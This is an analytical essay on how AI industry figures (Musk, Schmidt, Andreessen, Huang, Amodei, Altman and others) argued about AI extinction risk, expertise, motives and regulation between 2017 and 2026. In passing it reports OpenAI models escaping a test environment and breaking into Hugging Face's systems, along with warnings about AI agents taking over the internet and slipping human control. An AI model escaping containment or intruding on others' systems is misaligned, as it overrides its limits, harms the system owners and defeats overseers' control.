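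Brooks's claim was already false as a general rule. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, had been warning about advanced AI for years, and many of the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI survey saw some risk of an extremely bad outcome. Brooks's rule would also disqualify Zuckerberg, an optimist who was also outside the research community. Brooks's point about products was better because it drew on decades of building robots. But it was a reason to expect slow progress, and AI could still be dangerous if it took longer to develop.

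At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, Musk said that the biggest problem with "so-called AI experts" was that they thought they knew more than they did. He suggested that clever people define themselves by their intelligence and so dislike the idea that a machine could be much cleverer. He also said that he was very close to the cutting edge of AI and that it scared him.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with Musk's attack on Zuckerberg. In 2017 he said Zuckerberg was wrong because he knew too little about AI, but in 2018 he said people who knew a great deal were wrong because they overrated their knowledge. He could have made the two consistent by arguing that researchers at a few leading laboratories see things that most academics don't. But that would have meant relying on some AI experts against others, and his theory about clever people's pride could be used to dismiss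 either group. A similar theory could be used to dismiss the views of technology billionaires, on the grounds that they enjoy believing their industry will decide humanity's fate.

In May 2020 Jerome Pesenti, then the head of AI at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that Musk had "no idea what he is talking about" when he discussed AI. He added that there was no such thing as artificial general intelligence and that researchers were nowhere near matching human intelligence. Musk answered, "Facebook sucks". Pesenti knew far more about AI research than Musk did, and he was entitled to correct him on what the systems of 2020 could do. But his view of how far away human-level AI was amounted to a forecast, and it now looks wrong. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that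 could exceed even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The episode shows that someone can run a large AI laboratory and still misjudge the pace of progress, though it does not show that Musk was right about the danger.

### Who should set the limits

After the release of ChatGPT, executives argued more about who should control the technology. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, told NBC's *Meet the Press* that there was "no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". Hetzner reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that Schmidt wanted the main companies to agree among themselves to avoid "a race to the bottom". He thought early government rules were always too restrictive.

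The headline of Hetzner's article says Schmidt told the government to leave regulation to Big Tech, which slightly overstates his position. In the same interview, he proposed that the industry set the limits first, and said the government could put a regulatory structure around them once they were roughly right.

If people in the industry were the only ones who understood what AI could do, they would be the right people to describe the options, but not necessarily to choose between them, because their companies profit more from some options than from others.

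Schmidt did not apply his standard to other decisions about AI either. He had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended that the United States spend $40 billion on developing AI, a sum it called a "modest down payment". If politicians could understand enough, with expert help, to spend that money well, the same help would probably allow them to regulate AI too.

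His emphasis had changed by December 2024. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) quotes him telling ABC News that "the technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions". He attributed this view to Henry Kissinger, the late American secretary of state and his co-author on a book about AI, but he also said in his own voice that government had a role. The two interviews can be reconciled, since industry could set the first limits and others could revise them. But Schmidt also said in the later interview that people should think seriously about unplugging a system that can improve itself. Because that decision concerns a danger to everyone, it would be strange to leave it to the company that owns the system.

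### The extinction statement and Andreessen's reply

Sixteen days after Schmidt's NBC interview, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The statement was one sentence long and contained no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it together. Signing also required little of the executives. The statement included no request for companies to act, so a chief executive could sign it and approve a larger training run on the same day. Two months earlier, in March 2023, Musk had similarly signed an open letter calling for laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, and he registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month.

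After the signatures, nobody could plausibly say, as Brooks had, that the people alarmed about AI did not work in the field. Critics began to talk more about motives. A week after the statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay comparing the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" wanted a ban because they could make money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's account, the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and from free, open software.

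He also doubted the Baptists' stated reasons. He suggested that some researchers exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem more important, that others are paid to be pessimistic, and that the movement as a whole resembles a cult. These categories barely account for people who looked at the evidence and became worried.

The distinction between Baptists and bootleggers is useful because a law can benefit companies whatever its supporters intended. But Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, which stood to lose from the rules he opposed, so by his own test he was a bootlegger on the other side. His financial interest does not refute his argument, just as Altman's and Amodei's do not refute the statement they signed.

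Andreessen also made two arguments about AI itself, which deserve more attention than his account of other people's motives. The first was that AI is not alive, so it has no more reason to want to kill people than a toaster does. But the warnings do not depend on AI being alive. A chess program is not alive, yet it prevents its opponent from winning because its programmers built it to choose moves that do so. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI systems pursue goals in this sense and are good at it. Andreessen's second argument was that the danger is unscientific because nobody can say what would disprove it. This is partly fair, since a forecast of extinction is very hard to test in advance, but the claim in his title, that AI will save the world, is equally hard to test.

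### Huang and Amodei in 2025

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything said by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had recently warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. According to Huang, Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang recommended developing AI in the open instead of, as he put it, in a dark room.

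Huang accused Amodei of claiming a right that nobody had given him. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said that only his company could build safe AI, and Amodei later called the accusation an "outrageous lie" on the *Big Technology* podcast. Huang's summary was at best an inference. Amodei wanted rules for every developer, and Huang thought that strict rules would leave few developers in business. Huang's worry is reasonable and similar to Andreessen's, but it does not justify attributing the conclusion to Amodei.

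Both men had money at stake. Anthropic supported tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia wanted to sell those chips there. Huang did not apply his preference for openness very strictly to his customers, many of whom keep their best models secret. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### What the industry's employees asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing down. It had 1,171 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026 and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

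Unlike most of the executives' earlier statements, the employees' statement does not question anyone's knowledge or motives. It does appeal to inside knowledge, since it starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. But unlike Schmidt, the signatories conclude that industry, government and "society at large" may need the option to buy time. They explain that no company or country can easily slow down alone while its competitors carry on.

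Amodei and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, signed the statement, and they had more power than most signatories to act without waiting for the US government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government becomes involved. By the statement's reasoning, a company that thinks the world needs a way to verify a slowdown can begin by letting outsiders check what it does now.

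Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors the AI industry, told Nolan that "such strong consensus" between bitter rivals was a warning, though a list of signatures can't establish a consensus. Zhao's signature is perhaps the most interesting, because Facebook's head of AI mocked Musk's fears in 2020, and six years later Zhao, the chief scientist of the same company's AI division, asked for a way to slow down.

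### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports a more specific charge, that Anthropic was racing to build it first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

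Coxon's account resembles Huang's 2025 accusation that Amodei wanted to keep others out, but Coxon was describing how a company can persuade itself, even without bad faith, that racing is the responsible choice.

The headline of *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) attributes to an Anthropic whistleblower the claim that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. The whistleblower, Coxon, made a slightly different claim in his post, that the people building AI earnestly believe it could do so by the end of the decade. The difference affects how far an outsider should trust him, because a researcher who has worked in two leading laboratories is a good witness to what colleagues say in private, whether or not those colleagues can predict such a catastrophe.

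Several people with similar experience supported him within two days. The table uses the posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) to separate what they reported about their colleagues from what they said for themselves.

| Person | Position | About colleagues | For themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | They really believe AI could kill all humans | Over 10% within a decade; no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
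| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic, formerly at Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among her peers | No workable scientific plan yet for AI that improves itself |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | – | No probability for literal extinction, but humanity will need luck |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff at Anthropic | Many would give up their shares to improve the odds | Would do so for a 1% better chance of survival |
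| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many believe they are building something that could kill everyone | It was his job to work out how to prevent this |

These replies are strong evidence that fear of extinction is common in the laboratories. They don't establish how common it is, because employees who thought Coxon was wrong may have said nothing. An anonymous survey of all staff would give a better estimate, especially because Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press.

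The entries in the last column differ greatly in their value as evidence about the danger itself. Hubinger's figure of 10% depends on politics and on events nobody has seen, so it has the weaknesses of every other such estimate. But he also says that the frontier company where he leads alignment research has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and few people are better placed to know. Wang agrees in a post, as does Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in a blog post published two days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer.

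Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, also backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Amodei responded on 12 September. According to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, he wanted the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and concludes that the two men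 had never disagreed about the facts.

That goes slightly too far, since Coxon had called Anthropic irresponsible and Amodei presumably disagreed. But they agreed about much of the danger, and Coxon resigned while Amodei published a plan for continuing to build AI. They disagreed about what someone with those beliefs ought to do, and their knowledge of AI does not explain that disagreement.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

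Coxon knew that many people would see his warning as marketing, so he wrote in his posts that it was "not a marketing stunt". The suspicion has some basis, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and investors may pay more for a share in something powerful. Some executives' warnings fit this theory well. Confino quotes Musk saying in October 2024 that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a 10% to 20% chance of going bad, which an investor could take as good news.

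The theory fits the statements of September 2026 less well. Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public when its head of alignment science said that the company was not clearly on track to solve the problem, and it is difficult to see what the company gained from that. The theory also does not explain why specialists feared a machine takeover in 1972, when they had nothing to sell, or why people who have left the companies say the same things as people who have stayed.

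Thomas replied most directly, saying he would "burn" his shares for a slightly better chance of survival. Zeteo asks whether he and his colleagues will do so once the share sale makes them rich. The question is fair because nobody can accept the trade, so he gives up nothing by offering it. He could do something similar by donating his shares to safety research or by resigning. But an employee who kept both the job and the shares would not show that the fear was false, because they might believe, as Carlsmith does, that they can do more good by staying.

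A better test is to compare what companies say in public with what they ask of legislators. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported by Axios, was that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that feared losing control of its models might still oppose a badly drafted law. But if it opposed audits in general, it would be asking the public to trust its warnings while trying to keep outsiders from checking its safeguards.

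Anthropic's record is also mixed. It supported a California safety law, but it also drafted a federal bill, leaked in 2026, that would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that passing it was better than passing nothing. An outsider with no technical training can read lobbying records to see which burdens a company will accept because of the danger, although the records can't prove that an executive is lying about it.

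### The dissenters of autumn 2026

Huang remained the most prominent critic of the warnings. In July 2026 he had told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". In a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September he said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and he called the warnings irresponsible and unscientific. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, in its summary of an article by Hong (2026), presents Huang's claim as a 0% chance of AI doomsday, which leaves out the date. A prediction about 2030 is much easier to defend than one about the century, and someone could accept it and still share Hubinger's fears about later years.

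Even with the date, Huang did not meet the standard he set for others. He complained that the warnings had no basis in science, but no scientific method yields a probability of exactly zero for an event of this kind. Three days later, Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Huang had demanded an end to forecasts of doom, which he called "hurtful", although his own 0% was also a forecast. Experts need evidence to tell the public that a danger does not exist, just as they do to warn of one.

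Huang told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him, so the people issuing them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added, "I don't know what their motives are". This explanation leaves out the possibility that they honestly disagreed with him. He did suggest one motive in the same interview, saying that the laboratories were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have", not for more laws.

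Anthropic's leaked bill gives that suggestion some support, since it would have replaced state laws with a federal one. But Amodei had also proposed independent evaluators and common safety standards, which would place new burdens on his company. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) notes that Huang had said he wanted no new AI laws at all, rather than the stricter alternative. He argued that safety was mainly an engineering problem and that existing law was enough.

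Huang's own interests are at least as clear as those of the people he accused. Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, but that fear of rogue agents could also help the company, because security software needs chips too. On 28 September Nvidia launched a system for keeping AI agents under control, and one of its vice-presidents said the system could have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. If Anthropic's warnings are suspect because it sells AI, Nvidia's claim is suspect for the same kind of reason, since it sells the system.

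Huang's practical position was closer to Amodei's than his language suggests. He called safety "paramount" and said that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which Amodei could also have said. They disagreed about how fast that was and who should decide. Huang trusted engineers working under existing law, while Amodei wanted governments and outside evaluators involved. Huang's extensive knowledge of chips and the companies that buy them is relevant to how fast AI can grow, but it gives him no special insight into whether alignment research will succeed.

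Huang and Amodei met at a White House lunch on 29 September. According to people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. Stan, who retells the report, had not confirmed it independently. The executives had just agreed to sign a statement of safety principles, which Politico says Zuckerberg had drafted. Zuckerberg, like Huang, has largely dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. His view seems to have changed little since 2017, although his chief scientist had signed the July statement. Huang was also leading a campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", although he thinks people are too frightened of it.

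Other opponents objected on different grounds. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that America could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His argument is about how a rival country would behave, and it does not dispute the danger of AI or anyone's expertise or honesty. Carlsmith's example of two competing countries involves the same difficulty. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had already accepted that nobody could slow down alone, so they and Bessent disagreed mainly about whether an international agreement was possible.

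Martindale observes that the companies building the most advanced Western models favoured a slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much less keen. Each side's position suited its business. Limits on the most advanced models could protect companies that were already ahead, as Andreessen had argued. Supporters of open weights had a commercial reason to think the danger was small, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An outsider who discounted every view that suited the speaker's business would therefore have to discount most executives' views.

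### The proposals of November 2026

In late November Amodei objected to an Axios report about AI and free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei said AI must answer to democracy and accused rival executives of offering slogans. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei's phrase for this, "vibes-based" positioning. This was another complaint about motives, but others could hold Amodei to the same standard, because anyone can check whether a proposal is specific.

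Five days later, Amodei published a 4,000-word essay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that he called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced two measures at Anthropic. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and it would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore at one point describes this delay as holding back a release, but it applied to the start of training.

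Six weeks is a short time, and Anthropic chose both figures itself. Still, the delay shows that one company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, which weakens the argument that only a general agreement can help. Anthropic also gave something up by delaying, which it would not have done by signing a statement.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that there should be limits on how much more intelligent AI becomes than people, and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their pledge that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's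 control over its future. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Readers can weigh that argument about the danger without first deciding whether to trust Altman.

The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The education writer Stephen Downes thinks this makes the proposal worthless. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), he calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that can rise may still stop a company for years. Whether it does will depend on who decides when to raise it, which neither principle settles. If the companies judged one another's safeguards, each would have a reason to be lenient, since it would soon need the same approval.

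*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to AI's intelligence. In 2023, Schmidt also wanted the main companies to reach an agreement, because he thought nobody else understood the technology. Altman and Brockman's reason is that people must remain in control, which makes it harder for them to leave the choice of limits to the companies.
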